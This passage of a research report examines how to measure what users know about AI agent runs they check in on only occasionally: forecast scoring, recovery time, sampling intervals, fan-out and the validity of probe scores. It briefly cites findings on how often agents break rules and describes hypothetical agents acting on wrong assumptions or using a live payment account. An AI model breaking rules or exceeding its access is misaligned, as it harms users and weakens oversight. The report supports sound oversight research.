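
The context has to match exactly too. Some agents' software removes earlier reasoning from the prompt, and some keeps it. Mouseli and Moayedi found that this difference could change how often an agent broke the rules, especially when it acted without new reasoning.

### Scoring a forecast

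If the agent's next action is uncertain, a user who says "I'm 90% sure it will run the tests" gives more information than one who says "it will run the tests". Researchers can score such forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

Suppose the agent runs the tests next in 7 of 10 repeats from a checkpoint, and take 70% as the true chance for now. If the user says 90%, the expected score is

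0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

The best possible forecast is 70%, and its expected score is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term, 0.21 here, comes from the agent's unpredictability. No user can reduce it, however well they understand the run. The second term, (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, is the user's own error. A researcher comparing two displays should use this error instead of the raw score, because the raw score also depends on how predictable the agent was at each probe.

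A user who says 50% also has an expected score of 0.25, since 50% is also 20 points from the truth. So in this case, the user who is 90% sure is expected to score no better than one who has no idea.

One observed outcome is a noisy standard for judging a forecast. If the agent runs the tests, which happens 70% of the time, the user who said 90% scores 0.01 and the user who said 70% scores 0.09, so the worse forecast gets the better (lower) score. The better forecast scores better only on average, when the occasional large penalty for overconfidence is included. It would take about 84 independent forecasts like this one for the average difference of 0.04 to reach twice its standard error. A user who checks in twice in four hours won't provide that many.

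Ten repeats also give only a rough estimate. With a result of 7 out of 10, the 95% interval for the true chance runs from about 40% to 89%, so the user's 90% is barely outside it. Shen and colleagues ran two separate rounds of eight repeats from each of 30 points. The two success rates typically did not differ, but the largest gap was 38 percentage points.

This noise makes users look worse than they are. If the true chance is 70%, using the share from ten repeats in place of *p* gives a user who forecast 90% an average error of 0.061 instead of 0.04. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1), where *s* is the share of the *n* repeats in which the event happened. If the event happened in 7 of 10 repeats, the corrected error is 0.04 − 0.023 = 0.017. If it happened in 28 of 40, the corrected error is about 0.035. Corrected values for single forecasts can be negative,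 so only averages over many forecasts are informative.

### The cost and risk of repeats

When a question is only about the agent's next action, the software can easily ask the model for that action ten times and record the proposals without carrying any of them out. This is safe even if one of the proposals is a payment.

Predictions further ahead take more agent time to check, because the agent has to carry out its actions. If the question is whether the tests will pass within 20 minutes, ten repeats take 200 minutes of agent time. Running them in parallel cuts the wait to 20 minutes but requires ten copies of the environment. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 restarts for each failed attempt, though they were mapping whole runs rather than answering one question. If participants all see the same replayed run, the researcher can do the repeats once, but in a study of people's own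 work, each run needs its own repeats.

Researchers can save the checkpoint during the run and do the repeats later, but they shouldn't wait too long. Lou and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can change between sessions when its provider updates the model or its instructions, so repeats run a month later might test a different agent.

Runs with outside effects cannot safely be repeated in full. If the agent is sending test refunds to real customers, ten repeats could send ten more batches. *Belayer (2026)*, a system for recovering interrupted agent runs, guarantees recovery only if the agent cannot write to anything outside its sandbox. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real ones with side effects out of scope. Shen and colleagues cut their agents off from the network but could still rebuild only 74% of the selected runs exactly, because the others printed values that changed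 each time. A simulated payment service avoids sending real refunds, but the agent may behave differently with it if, for example, the simulation never refuses a login.

For these runs, researchers can ask about rules that the software enforces. If the settings require approval before any payment, "Will the agent be able to pay without asking you?" has a definite answer that researchers can check in the settings, whatever the model does. A parent who wrongly believes that approval is required may leave the agent unsupervised with access to a credit card.

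## Measuring awareness in users who check in only now and then

A user who leaves the payment run at 12:30 and returns at 14:00 may answer most probes wrongly and still be supervising the run sensibly, because the agent has kept working and much of what the user knew is out of date. Another user might get the same score because they never understood the run. A single score doesn't distinguish these two users or show how soon either would catch up after opening the agent's window.

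### Awareness on return, score after looking and recovery time

Awareness on return is the probe score at a check-in, measured before the user sees any display. When the user opens the agent's window, the software shows a few questions before the run. The score reflects what the user remembers from the last check-in and what they have worked out since.

To get the score after looking, the researcher gives the user a fixed time with the displays, say two minutes, then has the software hide them again and asks a second set of questions. This score depends much more on the interface than the score before looking does. The questions have to be new, because the first set will have alerted the user to its topics. The researcher can split the questions into two equivalent halves and alternate which half comes first from user to user.

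Recovery time is how long a returning user needs to reach a set probe score with the displays available. For the same reason, it is better to give different users different looking times and average their scores than to question one person repeatedly. Here are invented results for two displays:

| Looking time | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 45% | 55% |
| 1 minute | 60% | 72% |
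| 2 minutes | 75% | 84% |
| 4 minutes | 88% | 86% |

With a target of 80% and linear interpolation between the points, recovery takes about 2.8 minutes with display A and 1.7 minutes with display B. With a target of 87%, recovery takes about 3.8 minutes with display A, and display B does not reach the target within four minutes. Because the target changes which display has the faster recovery, the researcher should choose it before seeing any data and publish the whole curve.

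Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* that studies of interruption usually treat resumption lag, the time a person takes to get going again, as the main downside of leaving a task. Resumption lag would be misleading as a measure of awareness, because a returning user who types "carry on" after four seconds has resumed quickly but may know nothing about what the agent has done.

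Mark St. John and Harvey Smallman studied how people who monitor naval displays regain awareness after an interruption, and argued for displays that keep an explicit list of what has changed. Such a list would also help an agent's user, but after 90 minutes it might contain several hundred tool calls, and the removal of partial refunds could be one line in a file comparison.

### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

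The formula for the chance that an answer changes during questioning also applies to the time a user is away. If each fact about the run changes at random, on average once every 40 minutes, the chance that it is unchanged after 90 minutes is e^(−90/40), or about 11%. A user who perfectly remembers the display from 12:30 would still be right about roughly one fact in nine.

That user would score higher than 11% on multiple-choice questions, because a fact can change and then change back. With four options, and each change equally likely to lead to any of the other three, the remembered answer is right 29% of the time. After 90 minutes, then, remembering these facts perfectly is only slightly better than guessing, which is right 25% of the time.

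The next table adds the agent's status and its assumption about partial refunds, at the rates used earlier.

| Time away | Status (every 10 minutes) | Test results (every 40 minutes) | Assumption (every 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 61% | 88% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 47% | 88% |
| 90 minutes | under 0.1% | 11% | 69% |
| 4 hours | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 37% |

The longer a user has been away, the lower the chance that nothing has changed since their last look. Two groups of users who have been away for different lengths of time will therefore score differently on status questions even if they are equally attentive. The researcher should record the time since each user's last look and compare users with similar absences.

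The random model underestimates how well users can know facts that change in only one direction. Suppose a user saw at 12:30 that two of the four payment methods were finished, and knows that each takes about 40 minutes. The user can work out that all four are probably done by 14:00. This is projection, and a user who is good at it will do better than one who only remembers perfectly what they last saw.

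### Comparing a score with what the user could have known

To find out whether a low score means poor attention or only a long absence, the researcher needs a second answer key, built from what the user's display showed when they last left. Each answer is then compared with the current key and the old one. Suppose users give 100 answers to four-option questions after 90 minutes away, with these invented results:

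| | Correct answer is the same as before (29 questions) | Correct answer has changed (71 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right now | 23 | 14 |
| Right at the last check-in, wrong now | – | 43 |
| Wrong at both times | 6 | 14 |

Users remembered about two-thirds of what they last saw, since 66 of their 100 answers matched it. Their raw score was only 37%, but a user who remembered everything and answered from memory alone would have scored 29%. There is also weak evidence that some users reasoned about what had happened since they last looked. On questions whose answers had changed, users chose something other than the old answer 28 times. Half of those choices were right, compared with the third expected from picking at random among the other options.

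The old answer key should be based on what the display showed rather than on the actual state of the environment. If the interface never showed that the agent had a login for the live account, a wrong answer about it should be attributed to the interface. The researcher can score such questions separately.

Some users also see parts of the run while they are away. *Sidekick* (2026) presents a display for people who multitask with agents that operate a computer. The display signals the agent's state with colours, short text and thumbnails. Some participants in the study kept AI tools in small floating windows, in split screens or on a second monitor. A developer who has noticed a window change colour may know, without checking in, that the agent has stopped. The software should therefore log every notification and background signal, and the researcher should add what these showed to the old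 key.

### How people check in now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest public source on check-ins, analyses logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then fell somewhat. Four-hour absences within a single turn were therefore very rare, at least in early 2026, although one session can contain many turns.

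Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the software approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

That is plausible, but we can't tell from the logs what users knew. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Some reasons for interrupting require much more awareness than others. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which takes some understanding of the work. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which a user can often see from a spinner. A language model assigned these reasons, and the data come from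 one company's product.

Approval prompts are also becoming a less common reason to check in. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have by default sent each action to an automatic classifier instead of the user. A researcher who planned to ask a question just before each approval will now find fewer approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The company was explaining a product decision, so it had reason to stress how little attention the prompts received. Still, the point when a user has to accept a plan looks like a better time to ask, since users seem to read plans.

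Many absences last only a minute or two. Pu and colleagues call these micro-waits, which are too long to watch, too short to start anything else, and hard to predict. They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, but participants mostly found its trace illegible. Eleven switched to another work task and seven to their phones or social media. One missed the end of a run while watching for it, and said this happened "all the time".

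The team then ran an experiment with 16 people, each of whom did two tasks of about 15 minutes, making short videos or building small web tools. In one task they used the agent's normal interface. In the other they also had Sidecar, a side chat in the same browser tab that lists decisions the agent made without being told to and suggests things to try next. The median wait was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 with it. Participants left the tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 with it.

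They also felt more involved in what the agent was doing (a median of 5.0 out of 7, against 3.5), though five said novelty had affected their engagement. Six discovered unwanted decisions while the run was still going. Ratings of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5.0. But Pu and colleagues did not test what participants knew. Many said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code, so someone who never left the tab might still not have known what the agent had just done.

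Researchers learn little about micro-waits by measuring users' awareness when they return. If each fact changes every 40 minutes on average, 97% of the facts are unchanged after 76 seconds. But users can easily miss that the agent has finished or needs something. A better measure is the time between that event and the user's response, which the software can log without asking questions.

The participants who switched away described what Pu and colleagues call divided monitoring, where a person does a side task while repeatedly checking on the agent. Such a user has no clear period of absence. One workable rule is to ask the return questions only after the user has had no agent window or notification in view for at least five minutes, and to measure response time for shorter gaps.

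### How often a user should look

Human factors researchers studied the timing of looks long before there were agents. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, observed that an operator's eyes can fixate on only one place at a time, so someone who watches several instruments is really taking samples from each. The simplest theory of this kind borrows a result from signal processing. If the fastest fluctuation in a signal has frequency *W*, an observer needs at least

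*f* = 2*W*

looks per unit of time to follow it. A needle that takes at least 20 seconds to swing up and back needs a look every ten seconds.

In the NASA report *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) found strong support for simple theories about how often and how long people look at each instrument. They also proposed that the time until the next look depends on the last reading, and that queueing theory could describe what happens when several instruments need attention at once.

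Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, took costs and benefits into account. His procedure finds the interval between samples that gives the most value, assuming the supervisor resets the controls after each sample using the best information available.

A simple case in the same spirit can be worked out for the payment run. Let *c* be the time each look costs the user, *λ* the number of errors per hour, *h* the extra repair work for each hour that an error goes unnoticed, and *T* the time between looks. An error goes unnoticed for *T*/2 on average, so the cost per hour of running the agent is

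*c*/*T* + *λhT*/2,

and this is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λh*)).

Suppose a look takes three minutes (0.05 hours), the agent makes one serious error every four hours (*λ* = 0.25), and each hour an error goes unnoticed adds 0.4 hours of repairs. The user should then look once an hour, spending a total of six minutes per hour, half on looking and half on repairs.

If the agent has access to the live account and each hour a problem goes unnoticed creates 40 hours of repair work, the best interval between checks shrinks to six minutes. Checking and repairs then take an hour of the user's time for every hour the agent runs. That user should take away the agent's access rather than supervise it more closely.

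The calculation also gives a sensible standard for awareness. If facts change every 40 minutes on average and the user looks once an hour, then at a random moment about 52% of the facts are still as the user last saw them. To raise that figure to 80%, the user would have to look every 19 minutes, which would increase the time lost from 6 minutes per hour to nearly 11, so a researcher who expects 80% from a good supervisor would be asking this user to waste time.

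People do not sample perfectly even in simple settings. *Supervisory sampling and control* reports an experiment in which participants predicted a randomly varying signal, with a penalty for each sample and each error. They consistently departed from the best strategy in several ways.

Several of the theory's assumptions also fail for agents:

- An instrument has a fairly steady pace, but an agent might wait 40 minutes for a test suite and then switch the live shop over with one command. No value of *W* describes this. The idea that the last reading should set the next interval does carry over, because a user who sees that the switch is two steps away should stay.
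- Reading a dial takes a second, whereas catching up on a run may take longer the longer the user has been away. This matters less than it seems. If catching up takes time in proportion to the absence, the user does the same amount of reading whether it comes in one long check-in or several short ones, so the best interval stays the same.
- A look may not reveal the error. If each look catches it with probability *q*, it goes unnoticed for *T*(1/*q* − 1/2) on average. With *q* at 0.4, the best interval in the first example drops from an hour to 30 minutes. This assumes that each look is a fresh chance, and someone who misread the refund code at 13:00 will probably misread it again at 13:30.
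- Dials cannot call for help, but agents can. If they did it reliably, users would not need to sample at all. However, *JarvisBench* (2026) cites several studies to conclude that current agents are poorly calibrated on when to bring in a user who is only sometimes available.

### When not knowing is reasonable

Even a user who checks in at the best possible times will be unaware of many facts between checks. Researchers have to separate the harmless gaps in knowledge from the harmful ones.

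Suppose three users each fail to answer a question at 14:00. The first does not know that the agent is sending test refunds from the live account, which matters now because the user would stop it if they knew. The second does not know what the agent has named the new invoice functions, but can learn this at the final review without harm. The third does not know which tests are failing, but can find out in five seconds by opening the results page.

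To prepare for these differences, the researcher can mark each question before the study with the latest time at which knowing the answer would still prevent a loss. If that time comes before the user's next planned check-in, the fact matters now. Otherwise, the question counts toward a separate score. To find out who knows where to look, the researcher can reveal the displays after a wrong answer or a "don't know" and time how long the user takes to find the right answer.

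It is harder to decide how to treat users who have deliberately stopped following the work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. Some had done so by choice, checking less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. One said that the problem was discipline rather than awareness. Others had not noticed at the time, and one of them realised only after the AI had cited an article that did not exist.

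Users can have good reason to choose not to know what an agent is doing. People delegate to free their attention, and a user who follows everything the agent does has gained little. Similarly, we don't think a manager is failing because they can't say what a competent colleague is doing at a given moment. Dissanayake and colleagues accept that delegating routine work can be appropriate and that constant vigilance is not the goal.

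The case against it is that the choice depends on beliefs that may be wrong, and people can't correct them while they remain ignorant. The team's experiment provides some evidence. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the checks participants had to run before handing in their work. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the total. A participant could expose this by testing a charge together with an equal refund, but not by rerunning the example provided.

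Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they often checked the wrong thing, and in five tasks they produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it.

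This does not settle the argument, because some of the missed defects may reflect a reasonable choice. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not deserve more effort. But someone who knowingly checks less should be less sure that the work is correct, and most of these participants were very sure. The defects were also planted, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of them depending on the task, and everyone was at the screen throughout. Users who have been away for two hours might be more cautious because they know they have missed things, or less cautious because a finished result looks convincing.

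The experiment also suggests that people's vigilance depends on what they have just seen. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, users may decide to stop watching because of one good result.

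Chosen ignorance seems acceptable as long as users know what they are ignoring and their reasons still hold. A researcher can test both conditions. When users leave, the software shows them the list of states and asks which ones they do not intend to follow. Later wrong answers about those states count as chosen ignorance, and other wrong answers count as lapses. At the end, the researcher tells users what happened and asks whether they would have wanted to know sooner. A user who decided at 12:30 to ignore side effects because the agent was in a sandbox may say yes after learning that it got a live login at 13:10.

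Before users leave, they have to say which of the listed topics they intend to follow, because people who have just failed a question may claim they never meant to follow its topic. Seeing the list may make users follow the work more closely, so some should leave without seeing it.

### Neglect time, fan-out and several runs at once

When one person supervises several agents, each run goes without attention while the user looks at the others. Robotics researchers, notably Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, developed measures for this situation. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) describes neglect tolerance (*NT*) as the time between an operator's command and a notable drop in the robot's performance, and interaction effort (*IE*) as the time the operator needs to spend on the robot. The share of time that one robot demands is

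*IE* / (*IE* + *NT*),

and fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (*IE* + *NT*) / *IE*.

If an agent can work for 30 minutes before it needs the user, and the user then spends five minutes on it, the agent takes up a seventh of the user's time and the fan-out is seven. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study in which Olsen and Wood used a simpler estimate of the best number of robots, *NT*/*IE*, which would give six here. In their simulated search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

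Recovery time belongs in *IE*. Suppose the user spends four of the five minutes working out what has happened and one minute typing an instruction. A researcher who timed only the typing would calculate a fan-out of 31 instead of 7. A display that cut recovery time to two minutes would raise the correct figure to 11 without any improvement in the agent.

Fan-out works less well for agents than for robots because a neglected agent often doesn't slow down or stop. It may go on producing plausible work based on a wrong assumption, so nobody can see when its performance dropped. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) notes that researchers often treat neglect tolerance as a fixed property of a system, although it also depends on how complex the situation is and how much attention the robot has already had. An agent's neglect tolerance can fall from hours to seconds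 when its next step is a payment. High neglect tolerance isn't always desirable. *Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions* (2017) gives the example of medical professionals, who may want an agent that acts less independently.

The formula also assumes that no two runs need the user at once. If five runs each need the user a seventh of the time, independently, two or more will need the user at once about 15% of the time. Some of them will then have to wait, and the user's knowledge of those runs will become even more out of date.

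Software can help decide which run needs the user. *JarvisBench* tests an assistant that coordinates the user's attention across working agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the assistant, scores rose by 4.9 to 24.7 points on single-agent tasks and by 12.5 to 28.2 points on projects with several agents. These gains are in completed work, and could come from the user understanding the runs better or simply answering whatever the assistant brings up.

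Probes that cover several runs have to name each run by its task, because users may not be able to tell which run "the second tab" refers to once the display is hidden. Some questions should also span the runs, such as which one is waiting for the user, or which two have edited the same file. *ParallelPilot* has users rate how well they kept track of all their agents, but a rating can't reveal that someone has mixed two of them up.

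Wrong answer options can help separate users who mix up their runs from users who guess. Suppose a user has three runs going, on the payment code, the accounting export and the product pages, and the question is how many tests fail in the payment run. Two tests fail in that run, five in the accounting run and none in the product run. The researcher offers 2, 5 and 0 along with 3 and 7, which are true of no run. Suppose that of 60 answers, 33 are right, 22 match one of the other runs, and 5 match neither. If people who guessed chose each wrong option equally often, about five of the 22 would be guesses, and the other 17 (28% of all answers) would be mix-ups. The estimate is reliable only if the made-up options look as likely as the real ones.

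Users probably mix up runs most often when the runs are similar. Two participants in Pu and colleagues' study sometimes gave the same prompt to agents in different tabs to get varied results. A user who does this with the payment code could easily approve the version that dropped partial refunds while thinking of the one that kept them.

Average scores can also hide a neglected run. A user who scores 90% on four runs and 10% on a fifth averages 74%, and so does a user who scores 74% on all five. If the fifth run has the live account, the first user is much worse off. The researcher should report the lowest score as well as the average, along with the time since the user last looked at each run. The order of visits matters too, because someone who has just spent five minutes on the accounting export may carry its details into their answers about the payment code.

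## How far probe scores can be trusted

Suppose a study with good questions and a carefully checked answer key finds that users of one agent display answer 70% of the probes correctly and users of another answer 60%. A company might choose the first display on that basis. The choice makes sense only if the scores reflect what users know about the run and knowing more helps them supervise it.

### What a valid score has to do

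A probe score should change when awareness changes, so researchers test probes by varying something that ought to affect awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. With agents, it is easier to vary how long the user is away. If users who have been away for an hour do as well on status questions as users who left five minutes ago, either the questions are too easy or the users are getting the answers some other way.

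The score should also predict whether users catch and correct the agent's mistakes, since that is the main reason to care about awareness. The questions should not change how users behave.

It is hard to show that a probe score measures awareness rather than memory, skill or trust. When the display is hidden, users get no credit for an answer they don't remember, even if they could find it on the display in five seconds. To check for this effect of memory, researchers can ask equivalent questions with the display hidden and with it open. If a display improves scores only on the questions asked while it is hidden, it may have made details easier to remember without making the agent's run easier to follow.

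Skill can also raise scores, as it did with Balepur and colleagues' questions about students' code. An experienced payments developer might guess that refunds are causing trouble without looking at the run. The people who try the questions without seeing the run should therefore be as experienced as the real users.

Trust in the agent's report can inflate probe scores, and this is easy to overlook. If the report is right about nine of the ten facts probed, a user who believes it without checking anything will score 90%. To tell this user apart from one who knows the run well, the researcher needs to ask plenty of questions on which the report is wrong and score them separately.

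### The dispute over freeze probes

Endsley combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that both SAGAT and SPAM are sensitive to changes in awareness and predict performance. The average correlation with performance was 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to how Endsley calculated these figures. She counted a paper as fully predictive if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant, and she averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. Bakdash and colleagues found 241 correlations in 38 of the papers she reviewed, and this kind of filter would discard 124 of them. The overall average correlation was 0.46 with the filter and 0.29 without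 it.

Counting papers this way is generous because most papers tested several correlations and needed only one to be significant. The median paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation were 0.29, a single test with 24 participants would be significant 41% of the time, and at least one of three independent tests would be significant 1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 79% of the time. If awareness were unrelated to performance, 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of such papers would still count as fully predictive.

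Endsley justified the filter by arguing that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. This seems right, since an air traffic controller who knows the altitudes of aircraft won't necessarily make shorter radio calls. But researchers have to decide what is relevant before they see which correlations are significant. In a study of agents, they would write down in advance, for example, that scores on questions about side effects should predict whether users stop a harmful command, and that scores on questions about file names should predict very little.

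Larger reviews also find modest links between awareness scores and performance. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 correlations from 77 papers and got an average of 0.26, which means that awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual results was −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the link as moderate. Even the lower averages may be too high, because researchers often leave out results that were not significant. Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 such results in 14 of the papers they examined.

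SAGAT may still be the best available method. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 systematic reviews covering 38 measurement tools, found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for any other tool, and little for most of them.

De Winter, Eisma, Cabrall and two colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (2018). They argue that freeze probes depend on what people can remember and put into words, and that they interrupt the task. They analysed an experiment in which 86 people watched six dials for about ten minutes and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank, and participants wrote down the state of the dials on paper. Their scores were low and only weakly related to how many crossings they caught. The share of crossings during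 which they had glanced at the dial predicted their detection rate much better, with a correlation of 0.78 across people.

The task favoured eye movements, though. People can hardly catch a pointer crossing a line on a dial they aren't looking at, so glancing at the dial is nearly part of the performance it is supposed to predict. Six dials also leave little to understand or forecast, so the experiment mostly tested level 1 awareness. It provides little evidence about whether answers to a question such as "How does the new code handle partial refunds?" would predict what a developer does.

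The objection about memory is stronger for agents than for dials, because users can look up almost everything about a run. A hidden-display probe should therefore cover only what a user needs to know without looking, such as whether the agent can reach the live payment account. The objection about interruption matters less when the agent is doing the work.

### Guessing and short tests

Some users get probes right by luck. Suppose a user knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *g* of guessing correctly. The share of correct answers is then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which gives

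*k* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

A user who gets 70% right on four-option questions has a score of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% after correcting for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, the same 70% becomes 40%.

People can often rule out some options, so their chance of guessing correctly can be higher than one divided by the number of options. It is safer to estimate that chance from the scores of people who have not seen the run. If they get 40% right on the four-option questions, correcting for guessing lowers the user's score from 70% to 50%.

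The formula also assumes that people who do not know the answer choose at random, but users of agents often have a wrong answer in mind from the last check-in or the agent's report. In the invented example, users returning after 90 minutes got 14 of 71 questions right where the answer had changed. The corrected score is (0.20 − 0.25) / 0.75 = −7%, but the share of questions whose answers they knew cannot be negative. The researcher should report the raw score next to the corrected one and look at which wrong answers people chose.

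With *n* questions, the standard error of the corrected score is roughly

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) / (1 − *g*).

The user who got 70% right on ten four-option questions has a score of 60% after correcting for guessing, with a standard error of 0.145 / 0.75 = 0.19, or 19 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 22% to 98%, so we learn very little about one person from ten questions.

Scores are more precise for a group of users than for one user, but the gain is smaller than the number of answers suggests, because some people know more than others and so do well on many questions. Suppose 20 users answer ten questions each, and any two answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 200 answers then give the same precision as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 105 independent answers, and the standard error of the group's score is at most about 5 percentage points.

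The two displays at the start of this section scored 70% and 60%, or 60% and 47% after correction. If each had 20 users, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points, so the 13-point gap could easily be due to chance. A company that chose the first display because of this study would be making only a reasonable guess.

Short tests also make correlations with performance look weaker than they are. If a person's answers to different questions have a correlation of 0.1, six questions give a score with a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of the variation between users' scores comes from real differences between them. A true correlation of 0.45 with performance would then appear as 0.45 × √0.4 = 0.28. The averages of 0.26 and 0.29 in the reviews may be low partly for this reason. If so, awareness is more strongly related to performance than those averages suggest, but a six-question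 score is still unreliable. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 36 questions, far more than users will answer at a five-minute check-in.

### Records of what users looked at

Eye tracking doesn't require asking users anything, and it did well with the dials, but it is a less useful alternative to noisy probes for studying agents. Someone who has left the room produces no eye movements, and a researcher already knows that such a user is not looking. Even with the dials, gaze was much better at comparing people than at explaining single events. For any one crossing, the correlation between glancing at the dial and catching the crossing was 0.31. Single events matter with agents because a four-hour run might contain only one important event, such as the agent's first refund from the live account.

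Users can also look at a long trace without understanding it. In the last of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that participants often checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere, though an eye tracker would have recorded careful reading.

Records of which files and pages a user opened are cheaper and suit agents better, although they show more about ignorance than about knowledge. Suppose 60 users are asked how the new code handles partial refunds, with four options to choose from. These are invented results:

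| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the file comparison that shows the change (24 users) | 15 | 9 |
| Did not open it (36 users) | 10 | 26 |

Guessing alone would give about nine correct answers among the 36 users who never opened the comparison, so they probably knew nothing about the change. Among the 24 who did open it, 63% were right, or 50% after correcting for guessing. Skipping the question and counting everyone who opened the comparison as aware would have misclassified about half of those users.

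The records are therefore a useful addition to probes but a poor replacement for them. Researchers can use them to work out why a user answered wrongly and what might help. A user who never opened the comparison might need a notification, while one who misread it might need a clearer comparison. Researchers can also use the records to skip questions about things the user has had no way of finding out.

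### What ratings and output can hide

Most studies of agent displays ask people how aware they felt, measure how much work got done, or test whether people can spot a wrong result, rather than using probes or gaze. Two of the studies closest to this report's subject show how these measures can disagree.

*ParallelPilot* gives developers a planning screen, a log of each agent's work, and a dashboard that shows which agents have finished, stalled or asked a question. In a test, 16 developers from one company worked on two small apps, using ParallelPilot for one and only their usual kind of coding assistant for the other. They had 20 minutes and six tickets (requests for a particular change) for each app, and afterwards rated a series of statements from 1 to 7.

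| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Clear picture of overall progress | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Felt in control | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Interventions redirected the agent successfully | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Rated awareness rose sharply and throughput rose by 63%, but the small increases in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Users' knowledge of what each agent was working on increased, but this result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

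The two largest increases are believable, because the dashboard reported exactly what those statements describe. However, they provide no evidence about whether developers knew what the agents' code did. The researchers neither asked participants to review the code nor directly measured their understanding of it. Throughput is an even more indirect sign of awareness, because the tool also planned how to divide the work among agents, which could speed up work even for a developer who knew nothing about the agents' progress. The researchers checked that each completed ticket matched a change in the code, but this is weak evidence of the changes' quality.

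Some participants thought they knew the code less well with the dashboard. One described the change as "giving up my internal representation". Two others said that without it, switching between sessions had refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing. The dashboard may have improved awareness of status while reducing awareness of assumptions and side effects. Separate probe scores for each state could have tested this, but the ratings can't.

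The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had a correct answer for each task, but participants judged finished work rather than work in progress. Twelve people each judged the results of eight runs, four with the original Magentic-UI display and four with the new one that lists requirements and assumptions. Half of the results were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 results correctly with the original display and 37 of 48 with the new one.

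The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct results that participants rejected when they used the original display. When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the original. When they missed an error, their confidence in the result averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original. With so few participants, both differences are very uncertain, and the interval for the time saving includes zero.

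People felt more confident with the new display but found no more errors, so a study that asked only about confidence would have favoured it. This is a good reason to distrust self-ratings when comparing displays. Unwarranted confidence is also a problem for awareness, because a user who feels sure about a wrong result has no reason to check it again.

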